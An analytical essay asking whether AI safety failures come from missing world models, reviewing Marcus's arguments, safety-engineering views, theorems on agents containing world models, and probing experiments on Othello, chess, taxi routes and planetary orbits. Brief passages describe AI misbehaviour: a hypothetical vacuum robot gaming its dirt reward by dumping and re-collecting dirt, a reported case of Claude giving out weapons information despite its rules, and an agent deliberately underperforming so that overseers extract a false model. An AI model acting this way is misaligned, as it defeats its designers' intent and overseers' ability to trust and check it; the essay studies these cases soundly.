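# Do AI safety problems come from systems that lack a world model?

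## The two views and how to test them

A world model is whatever in an AI system represents its surroundings and predicts how they will change, including in response to the system's own actions. A delivery robot has one if it holds a map of the streets and can predict where it will be after a left turn. Some researchers hold that AI systems, especially language models, are unsafe because they lack a reliable world model. They argue that a system that cannot keep track of people, objects and consequences will eventually hurt someone, however carefully its makers word its instructions. Other researchers reply that a system can do harm without representing its surroundings at all, and that a better world model does not give a system a reason to avoid harm.

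The answer affects where safety work should go. Several groups are already building world models, mostly to make AI more capable. Marketplace (2025) lists Google's robotics work and projects by the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* reports that LeCun's new company wants to build systems that "understand the physical world". This research also counts as safety research if missing world models cause most of the harm, but if they cause little of it, the research may produce systems that do the same damage more competently.

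### What the term means

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI needs world models to be safe. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (June 2025), he defined them fairly strictly, as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of a set of entities in some slice of the world. A database of people and their addresses counts, and so does the part of a video game that tracks where each character stands. Another of his examples is an ant, which keeps a running estimate of its position as it wanders and can therefore walk straight home. Models like the database are explicit, meaning that they are separate components people can inspect and update. An implicit world model is information that researchers can recover from a network's behaviour or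 internal activity, although nobody designed a component to hold it. Marcus wants the explicit kind, with humans programming in some of the rules of the world, as he told Marketplace.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, has a leaner definition. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from the true probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that an environment in state $s$ moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. A world model is any approximation $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ whose error stays within a bound:

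$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon$$

The definition does not refer to entities, so a table of probabilities would satisfy it. Even a detailed static map would not, because it doesn't predict anything. In a footnote to the June 2025 essay, Marcus wrote that his own use of "world model" means something closer to a physics engine, and that he doubts next-state predictors will be enough for artificial general intelligence. He allowed that a broad reading of "state" might cover both.

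In its loosest sense, "world model" means roughly the same thing as understanding. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, calls understanding ill-defined but says a key part of it is having compressed mental models that capture causes and yield predictions. Some of her examples of what goes wrong without such models involve narrow systems, which are built or trained for one kind of task and have no competence outside it. *International AI safety report 2025* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) describes general-purpose AI, by contrast, as AI that can do many different tasks, such as writing, coding and translating. In one of Mitchell's examples, a narrow system had learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. When researchers shifted the paddle's height by a few pixels, the system's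 performance plummeted. It had apparently learned patterns of pixels, and nothing that corresponded to a paddle. It lacked grounded understanding, or grounding, which means having representations tied reliably to the real things they stand for, so that they support correct inferences in new situations.

Researchers still have not settled on one meaning of "world model". *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 works, found that computer-vision researchers often use the term for video generators, while people who work on language models may mean a simulation in text. A few months later, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricted the term to compressed models of how the physical world changes state. The same language model can therefore lack a world model in Marcus's sense but have one in the reinforcement-learning sense.

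It also matters whether a system has no world model or has one with a mistake in it. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a definition that covers only the current state, not the effects of actions. They illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner whose network reduces a living room to the robot's place on a floor plan. If the plan leaves out a staircase, the robot may fall down the stairs because its world model is wrong. A cheaper robot that turns whenever it bumps into something may fall too, but it has no floor plan to correct.

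There are degrees between having a world model and lacking one. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, which runs from a look-up table of memorised answers to a map, then to an orrery (a mechanical model of the solar system, which shows motion but not what would happen if the Sun were heavier), and finally to a full simulator. The world models researchers recover from language models tend to be patchy. In September 2025, Quanta Magazine compared them to the elephant in the parable of the blind men, a bit of snake here and a chunk of tree there. Marcus accepts incomplete models as long as they are stable and trustworthy. But if any factual error counts as a missing world model, the claim that safety problems come from lacking one becomes nearly empty, since people with good world models often get facts wrong.

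### Marcus's argument

Marcus has built his case over several years. In a 2023 essay, he replied to Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had found that language models encode the rough locations of cities and took this as evidence of "literal world models". Marcus mostly accepted the data but objected that correlating with location is different from having a map. The recovered positions put some North American cities in the Atlantic, and his co-author Ernest Davis doubted that the system used those positions for anything, such as calculating distances. Marcus then argued that safety would probably never emerge from "hit-or-miss systems" that substitute correlation for structured representations that people can query.

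In the June 2025 essay, Marcus argues that a language model has no single place that holds everything about a given person and no procedure for updating it. He says this is why ChatGPT could call the actor Harry Shearer British even though his Wikipedia page gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. Marcus uses the same kind of failure to explain why models break rules. Anthropic instructed its model Claude not to provide information that people could use to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but Adam Gleave, a safety researcher, reported that Claude gave out such information anyway. Marcus argues that this happened because Claude cannot relate the words "biological weapons" to a model of human biology or to a model of the conversation it is in.

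By December 2025 he was saying more bluntly of language models, "You can't really align them," meaning that nobody can make them reliably do what their makers intend. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, he complained that the models hallucinate even when people tell them not to, and that they could likewise ignore instructions not to harm humans.

As a list of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

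1. A language model stores correlations, mostly between bits of language, and keeps no stable record of the things the words stand for.
2. To apply a rule, a system has to recognise that the present situation is one the rule covers, and this takes a link from the rule's words to things in the situation.
3. Without a stable record of those things, the link is unreliable.
4. So a language model can repeat a rule and still break it, and instructions alone will not make it safe.

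Whether language models really store only correlations is a question for experiments, and the illegal chess moves that Marcus likes to cite are one piece of evidence among many. His inference from broken rules to a missing world model looks weaker to me. Gleave's report establishes that Claude broke its rule, but not why. Claude may have failed to register that the request fell under the rule, which is Marcus's reading. Or it may have registered this and answered anyway, because its training had favoured helpful answers over refusals in similar conversations. The output alone doesn't show which happened, and a better world model would fix only a failure to register. Even if all of Marcus's premises are true, he has argued only that a reliable world model is necessary for keeping rules, not that it is sufficient.

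### The opposing view

The opposing case has two parts, and different people have developed them.

One view is that a system can cause harm just by affecting the world. Safety engineers have long worked on this assumption. Leveson (2013) introduces a method of hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and notes that it identifies many causes of loss that involve no failure or unreliability. The method is based on the idea of a hazard, which Thomas (2013) defines as a condition of the system that will lead to an accident in the worst surrounding conditions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses nearly the same definition. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of an open staircase is in a hazardous state whether its floor plan is good, bad or absent. An engineer can establish that without asking what the machine understands. The computer scientist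 Stuart Russell has made a similar point about the algorithms that choose what people see on social media.

The other part is that knowledge does not determine what a system pursues. A system's objective is whatever its training or programming makes it pursue or score highly, and it is separate from the world model. Richens and colleagues describe planning as a procedure that turns a world model and a goal into a way of acting. With a different goal, the same model produces different behavior. Chu and colleagues make the same distinction. They say the planner and the reward use the world model but are not part of it, and that a weather emulator can be a good world model without a planner.

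A better world model can make behaviour worse when a system's objective is misspecified, meaning that the system can meet it in ways its designers did not want. Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns a point for every gram of dirt it picks up. With a crude model of its surroundings, it will mostly just clean. With a model good enough to predict the results of unusual actions, it may work out that it can earn more points by emptying its bin onto the carpet and picking up the dirt again.

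In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers two ways to make advanced AI safer: shaping what motivates a system and shaping which options are open to it. He worries most about situations in which a system could go against its makers and succeed. Teaching a system more facts about the world changes neither its motivations nor its options.

Defenders of world models reply that some safe objectives presuppose grounding, because an objective such as "do not hurt anyone" is useless in a machine that cannot tell people from furniture. That seems right, but it leaves open how many actual harms resulted from a lack of grounding.

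### How much the claim covers

People who blame AI's dangers on missing world models may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that missing models cause some failures. One well-documented case would establish this, and hardly anyone would deny it. A stronger claim is that they cause most failures. Testing this requires counting failures, and the result depends heavily on which ones are included. A collection of chatbot errors will yield a different proportion from a collection of injuries. The strongest claim is that missing world models are the root of the whole problem. If so, supplying one should make the other problems go away, and a system that did harm with an accurate model of what it was doing would be direct evidence against the claim.

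Safety engineers tend to be wary of naming a single root cause. In *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop*, Thomas describes a 1972 American Airlines DC-10 flight in which a cargo door blew out and part of the floor collapsed, severing the control cables and hydraulics that ran along it. Thomas asks his audience what the "root" cause was and whether there is one correct answer. The door, the floor and the routing of the cables are all reasonable candidates, since a better design of any of them might have saved the controls.

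Marcus is hard to place on this scale. In 2023 he wrote that AI is unlikely ever to be trustworthy without explicit cognitive models, which treats such models as necessary but does not attribute every safety problem to their absence. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, comes closer to the strongest claim, but for a different reason. He argues that large neural networks are intrinsically unreliable because nobody can make or validate a tractable theory of how one works, and he proposes using world models as the basis of a guardrail, a constraint that rules out harmful actions whatever the network does.

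Marcus has more recently named other causes as well. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, says that models lack "enough common sense to refrain from harm", a phrase that combines what a model knows with how it behaves. He also blames the decision to give internet access to language-model agents (language models that use software tools to act over many steps), the lack of independent scientific review, and chief executives with financial conflicts of interest. None of these last three causes is a gap in what a model knows. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 but insists that it already causes harm.

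### Three questions for each case

Individual cases are easier to judge than the general claim, and three questions help to sort them.

*Was the relevant fact missing from the system's model?* Good performance is weak evidence that a system has a model. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Harmful conduct is equally weak evidence that the fact was missing, as the weapons example showed. Investigators need more direct evidence, such as sensor logs, design documents or a network's internal activity.

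*Would adding the fact, with the system's objective and powers unchanged, have prevented the harm?* For the Breakout player the answer is probably yes, if one counts a lost game as the harm, because its score matched what its designers wanted and it lacked only a proper representation of the paddle. For the vacuum cleaner that earns points for dirt, the answer is no. The objective and powers must stay unchanged because engineers often change several things at once when they upgrade a system, and an improvement that came from a new objective or a tighter restriction can be mistaken for an improvement in understanding. Since the question is about something that did not happen, the answer will often be no firmer than "probably".

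*What did stop the harm, or could have?* Everyone on the DC-10 survived because the pilot, Bryce McCormick, had trained himself to fly with the engines alone, a precaution that did nothing to fix the cargo door. Similarly, a gate at the top of the stairs protects both the robot with the faulty floor plan and the robot with none. A missing fact may cause an accident without being the easiest or most reliable thing to fix. Marcus's own emergency remedy, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026), is for companies to withdraw such agents until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes. A recall takes away a system's powers without changing its model of the world.

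## What mathematical results say about agents and world models

Success at one game, such as tic-tac-toe, is poor evidence that a system has a world model, but success at a very wide range of tasks is better evidence. Since 2024, researchers have proved several theorems showing that any sufficiently competent agent must have learned a model of its environment. These theorems are of limited help in identifying any systems that are unsafe because they lack such a model, mostly because the theorems don't rule out an incompetent agent that has one.

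The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem is much weaker than its slogan. It shows only that some optimal regulator acts as a deterministic function of the system's state, which can be as trivial as doing the same thing in every state. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite of the slogan, that the world is its own best model and a machine can behave intelligently by sensing and acting without representing the world internally.

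### Adapting to changed conditions

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and the conditions it is used in. Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must have learned to cope with such shifts without further training. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment, but can't make random decisions and see who gets better.

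They measure performance by regret, which is the gap between the average payoff of the best possible decision rule and the average payoff of the agent's own rule:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Here $U$ is the payoff, $\pi$ is the agent's rule and $\pi^*$ is the best rule. In this setup, a shift is an intervention: something outside the system sets a variable to a new value, or changes it by a rule that ignores the other variables. For example, an intervention might move an object in an image ten pixels to the left. A shift can also be a mixture of interventions, where one happens with some probability and another happens otherwise.

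For almost all tasks of the kind studied, an agent with zero regret under every such shift has learned the causal model of everything that affects the payoff. "Learned" means that someone who knew only the agent's decisions, the list of variables and the payoff function could work out which variables influence which, and with what probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the recovered model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. "Almost all" excludes some finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes how much the payoff varies but never changes its average.

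The proof looks for the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose the doctor has to decide whether to treat patients for a complication without being able to see who has it. The doctor scores a point for treating a patient who has the complication, or for leaving alone a patient who doesn't. In one scenario every patient has taken a certain drug, and 20% of them develop the complication, so the best decision is not to treat. In another scenario every patient has the complication, and the best decision is to treat. Now mix the two, so that a patient comes from the first scenario with probability $q$ and from the second otherwise. The best decision changes when half the patients in the mixture have the complication:

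$$0.2q + (1-q) = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 0.625$$

An observer who did not know the 20% figure could calculate it after seeing the switch at $q = 0.625$. The observer could then repeat the exercise with patients who have not taken the drug. If the switch comes at a different $q$, the drug affects the complication. With enough questions of this kind, the observer can reconstruct the whole causal graph, including links between variables that the agent never sees directly.

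This partly supports Marcus's complaint about systems that substitute correlation for structure. Records may show that fever and infection go together, but they generally don't show which causes which, and a doctor needs to know that to predict what happens when a drug suppresses the fever. An agent that copes with every shift must somehow have worked out such causal relations. But coping with every shift is a very demanding condition, because it includes interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer shifts would reveal a less complete model.

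Their theorem also applies only to tasks in which the agent's decision does not change the circumstances that determine its payoff, so it covers labelling an X-ray but not driving a car. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with an extension to sequences of decisions that do change those circumstances.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

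Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. The environment has a finite set of states and actions, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is again the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A simple goal is to reach some set of states now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of $n$ simple goals to achieve in order. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by following a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

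Here $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate, which is closely related to the regret defined above but not the same. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest chance any agent could have. If the best possible maintenance robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

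The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on a certain rug with probability 0.3, and someone frees it each time. An observer gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways: beep first and then get stuck at most $k$ times in 20 attempts, or flash a light first and then get stuck more than $k$ times. Its first action commits it to one alternative. When $k$ is 5, the first alternative has a 42% chance of success and the second has 58%, so a good agent flashes its light. When $k$ is 6, the chances are 61% and 39%, so it beeps. The observer sees the switch at 6 and estimates the probability as 6 out of 20, or 0.3, without watching the robot drive onto the rug.

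A less competent agent gives a blurrier answer. With a failure rate of 0.3 it could already beep when $k$ is 5, because 42% is just over seven tenths of 58%. The observer would then estimate 0.25. Richens and colleagues prove that the error, for any $\delta$ below 1 and any depth $n$ above 1, satisfies

$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

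where $\hat{P}$ is the estimate. For goals of depth 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, a transition with a true probability of 0.5 has an error of at most about 0.11. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would give the same guarantee at a depth of 442. Even a rather poor agent must therefore have picked up a good model if its success extends to long enough goals. The result holds whatever the agent's architecture or training, and the proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals.

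Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. For goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as experience increased. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. However, the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment tests the extraction method and leaves open whether ordinary training produces a model. Researchers who probe trained networks have more direct evidence on that.

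Pursuing new goals in a familiar environment also takes less knowledge than adapting to a new environment. If two variables change together at each step, the transition probabilities can be the same whichever causes the other. An agent could be excellent at every goal in one hospital and still be unable to predict what a change in treatment would do.

### Rare events

For a transition with a probability of 1%, the same depth and failure rate give a maximum error of about 2 percentage points, so estimates of 0% and 3% would both satisfy the bound. For a transition that happens once in 10,000 tries, the maximum error is about 21 times the true probability. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value for the 1% transition, $n$ would have to be about 22,000.

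An either-or goal of depth 49 allows 24 attempts, and an event with a 1% chance has a 79% chance of not happening in any of them. A perfectly informed agent therefore bets on "never", as does an agent that thinks the event is impossible. An optimal agent makes the same choices on these goals for every probability below about 2.8%.

Many accidents are rare events of this kind. A robot might tip over at the top of the stairs once in 10,000 passes, and it could be competent at every goal of depth 50 without a usable estimate of that risk. The bound is an upper limit, so the robot may know much more than the theorem guarantees, but a safety engineer can't infer that from its general competence. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the general point that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test.

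In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose each action from the current state and the goal. They prove that an imperfect agent of this kind cannot keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 as goals become arbitrarily deep. They conclude that such agents will have accurate models of some parts of the world and not others, and they propose certifying individual transitions. Their bound on model error is tighter at small failure rates. With $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it limits the error on a 1% event to about 0.013, which is still larger than the event's probability of 0.01.

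They also tested the method in a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door at transitions that had passed certification, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when its goal was to write on the paper. Knowing which transitions fail is useful before deploying a robot, but certification requires the true probability of a transition, or a good estimate from a simulator or logs. Engineers often don't have that number for a rare accident.

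### Agents that seek only immediate outcomes

Richens and colleagues' second theorem concerns myopic agents, which seek only the immediate outcome of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the outcome, but not how likely. If driving forward is the best way to pick up dirt in the next second, a myopic vacuum cleaner drives forward whether the chance of success is 90% or 9%.

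The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. An optimal myopic agent's choices are therefore compatible with any value of any given probability, and no procedure can narrow the range from those choices alone. The agent might still contain a model, but it does not need one to choose optimally.

This result helps the opposing side, because even an optimal agent can cause harm without a world model if its objective is short-sighted enough. A myopic agent seeks only short-term results, but its actions can have consequences long afterwards. The vacuum cleaner that takes the best action for the next second may knock over a lamp and start a fire ten minutes later. It has done its task perfectly, and the theorem gives no reason to think that it ever represented lamps, fires or the next ten minutes.

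### Chance and hidden information

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. Real systems often violate both assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes them, with some trade-offs.

Randomness makes the agent's choices less informative. An agent that flipped a fair coin at every either-or goal would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate and reveal nothing, so Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half. The guarantee is also looser. With a failure rate of 0.1 and goals of depth 49, the error bound is about 0.19 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.09 for a probability of 0.01, which is nine times the probability itself. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough for agents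 that don't randomise.

The extension to hidden information applies even when every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states and carry no penalty for taking a long time. After its first action, the agent can therefore achieve the best possible success rate by moving at random for as long as necessary, and it may reach its goal without noticing. Only the first action requires knowledge of how the world works, because the agent has to know which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes accepts that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities at all.

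Nayebi studies the harder version, in which tests refer to observations. Different hidden mechanisms can then produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance does not by itself identify the true transition probabilities, but it does require memory. If a robot's tasks depend on whether the stair gate is closed, and its camera cannot show this, the robot has to remember whether it closed the gate. Nayebi also allows random choices and replaces the worst-case failure rate with an average over goals, which is easier for a real system to satisfy.

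Which version applies to a real machine depends on how the machine is scored. A vacuum cleaner scored by its own dirt sensor has a goal about observations, so it could score well without distinguishing a clean floor from a blocked sensor.

### Recoverable and explicit models

None of these results shows that agents have the explicit model Marcus asks for. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's choices encode a model. The agent may not use this model to plan, and may have no component that holds it. A huge table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem as well as a simulator would. An engineer can add a new wall to an explicit map, but editing the probabilities recovered from an agent's choices would not change what the agent does, because they are only a readout.

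The extracted model would itself be large, with almost two million combinations of state, action and outcome for a maze with 625 states and five actions, although most of those combinations are impossible. Richens and colleagues nevertheless hope that overseers could extract models from capable agents and use those models to improve safety, since the guaranteed accuracy improves with the agent's competence. The method depends on the agent pursuing the test goals as well as it can, because an agent that deliberately chose badly would yield a false model.

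The theorem also assumes that the environment is finite and stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities never change, but roads, hospitals and other people do change. I think the assumption that the agent can get from every state to every other state matters more for safety. The proof depends on this because the agent has to repeat the same transition many times. The assumption fails if a patient can die or the robot can break a vase that nobody can mend, so the 2025 theorem does not directly cover irreversible harm.

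### What a failure shows

The 2025 theorem states that if an agent is competent at the goals in question, an observer can recover a model of its environment. An agent without a recoverable model must therefore be incompetent at some of those goals. The theorem does not imply that an agent that fails has no model.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can have a good model and plan badly with it. Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions because poor performance there may come from either the planning or the model. They also prove that an observer who sees only a failing agent's behaviour can construct a false world model under which that behaviour would count as competent. The illegal chess moves that Marcus cites could likewise come from bad planning or a bad model.

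A high failure rate also doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model, because the agent may have refused. The theorem counts any goal an agent doesn't achieve as a failure, whatever the reason. Suppose an agent with a perfect model of a building is told to set it on fire and refuses. If a willing agent could have succeeded, the refusing agent's failure rate on that goal is 1, the worst possible score, even though refusing was the safest response.

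An agent without a world model will be bad at some task, but its failure may be harmless, so the valid inference does not directly imply danger either. For example, the agent that went round in loops instead of writing on a sheet of paper caused no harm.

### One model serves many goals

In these theorems, a goal is a set of states to reach, with no moral content, so "the building is empty" and "the building is on fire" both qualify. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse of their main result, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decisions for any payoff that depends on the model's variables, without further data. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to the error. An agent can use the same knowledge of drugs and diseases to find a dose that cures a patient or one that poisons them.

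These mathematical results don't determine which goal an agent will pursue. Training a language model to understand people may also make it behave better, but that is an empirical claim about training, and none of the theorems here implies it.

A defender of world models could reply that an agent needs a causal model even to represent the goal of avoiding harm. Richens and Everitt note that researchers have used causal models to define harm, deception and intent. But a model of transition probabilities may not be enough to represent that goal. Nayebi proves that knowing the exact probability of each outcome under each action does not, in general, determine what would have happened to the same individual under a different action. Suppose half of all patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. These probabilities are consistent with the treatment making no difference to anyone,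 and also with it saving half the patients and killing the other half.

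## Experiments that look for world models in trained networks

Researchers testing whether ordinary training produces world models have mostly used board games, street maps and simple physics, where they know the true state at every step and can compare it with what a network has learned. They have found internal models, including one that has been shown to guide a network's behaviour. They have also found networks that score almost perfectly on their training task but fail as soon as something unexpected happens.

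### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a player can use a square therefore depends on the colours of other discs, which may have changed several times during the game.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on lists of Othello moves. Each move was a label for one of 60 squares, and the data included no description of the board or the rules. One version was trained on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The second version's top prediction for the next move was illegal only about once in 10,000 tries. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without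 any games that began with a particular first move did almost as well on games that began with it.

Li and Hopkins's team tested what the network had learned by using a probe, a small second network that predicts a given fact from the first network's internal activity. Their probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. It got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the Othello network had random weights. The trained network's activity therefore contained information about the board, but the network might not have used it. Ernest Davis raised the same doubt about the city locations in language models.

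The researchers tested this by editing the network's internal activity partway through its computation until the probe read a slightly different board, such as one with a single disc changed in colour. When the network then finished its computation, its predictions changed to fit the edited board. Over 1,000 tests, the predicted set of legal moves contained an average of 0.12 errors when judged against the edited board, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

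That is strong evidence that a network trained only on sequences can build an implicit world model and use it. Marcus called the Othello result the only solid one of its kind he had seen, and said he knew of nothing comparable in more complicated games, but there was already one for chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Adam Karvonen (2024) read the positions of the pieces out of a small network trained on chess games, and edited them too. But each network was trained only on a huge number of games of Othello or chess, so these results don't show how well a general language model keeps track of a conversation or a hospital ward.

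### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that predicting legal moves is a weak test of a world model. Its example is a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

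"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. The compression test checks whether a network allows exactly the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The distinction test uses sequences that lead to different positions, and checks whether the network picks out the continuations that are legal in one position and illegal in the other. The random Connect-4 program cannot pick out any such continuations, so it fails the distinction test completely.

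To try out the tests, they built routes through Manhattan from the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Their street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a list of compass directions and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one from random walks through the streets.

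All three networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their next turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their internal activity more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of test journeys that were not in its training data. But it scored only 10% on compression, which tests whether a network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. The random-walk network scored 50%. The test is strict, since a single discrepancy in 30 sampled continuations counts as complete failure for that pair of routes.

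Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, and added a false one only when the network's route made no sense without it. The resulting map has streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled north-west that heads east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross the others. Random errors do not explain these streets, because the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real Manhattan when the researchers gave it correct routes corrupted at the network's error rate. Still, the algorithm added the false streets to fit bad directions, and the network may not contain anything as definite as a wrong map.

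The researchers added detours to test whether an inaccurate map matters when the network gives good directions. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table shows the share of routes that stayed valid to the end.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
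| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The fall in the first row suggests that one unexpected turn was enough to ruin nearly every route it affected. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so at a detour rate of 1% only about a third of routes would contain a detour, yet the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. A driver with a map would plan a new route from the intersection where the detour led.

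The random-walk network (third row) coped when half of its turns were replaced at random, even though its directions produced the impossible flyovers. A network can therefore do badly on compression and imply an absurd map, yet still be robust to a good deal of disruption. Variety in training seems to have helped, since random walks pass through many unusual places, while shortest routes include no examples of what to do after a wrong turn. The random-walk network also had the most data. Network size alone can't be the reason, because the network trained on simulated traffic was just as large and did worst of the three.

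The same pattern appeared when the researchers retested the two Othello networks. The network trained on championship games completed only 5% of games legally when they replaced 10% of its moves at random. The network trained on random games always completed at least 97% legally, even when they replaced half of its moves. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests. This fits the theorems, which guarantee a good model only when an agent succeeds at a wide range of goals.

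Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that allowed exactly the same seatings, and asked after each set whether a further statement was possible. In 79% of cases, GPT-4 contradicted itself on at least one of five statements. If the contradictions were independent, it contradicted itself on about one statement in four. This is close to Marcus's complaint that language models keep no stable record of a situation, although GPT-4 is now several generations old.

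### Planets without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions, but Isaac Newton found a law that explained their paths and also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict the planets' positions has also learned something like Newton's law.

Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a list of positions. It predicted a planet's next position very accurately, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the previous position.

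To find out what the forecasts were based on, the researchers devised an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is the way a learning system tends to generalise when its data leave several possibilities open. In one of their simpler experiments with the probe, a counter moves along a line of five positions. It starts at position 1, and the network sees only lists of steps (left, right or stay). "Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3.

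1. The researchers label each of the five positions 0 or 1 at random.
2. They give the trained network 100 lists of steps with the matching labels, and train it a little further on these.
3. They have it label lists that were not among the 100.
4. They repeat the whole procedure with 100 random datasets, starting from the original network each time.

A network that generalises by position will give the same label to any two lists that end in the same place, whatever the labelling happens to be. It will also often give different labels to lists that end in different places. Write $\phi(x)$ for the position where list $x$ ends, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ for the label the network gives it after training on dataset $D$. The two scores are

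$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

which the researchers rescale so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On the line with five positions, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting positions (R-IB) and 0.68 for distinguishing them (D-IB), even though its top prediction for the next step was always legal. It was more likely to confuse positions that allow the same next steps. The three positions in the middle of the line all allow left, right and stay, so a network that only has to predict legal steps has little reason to tell them apart.

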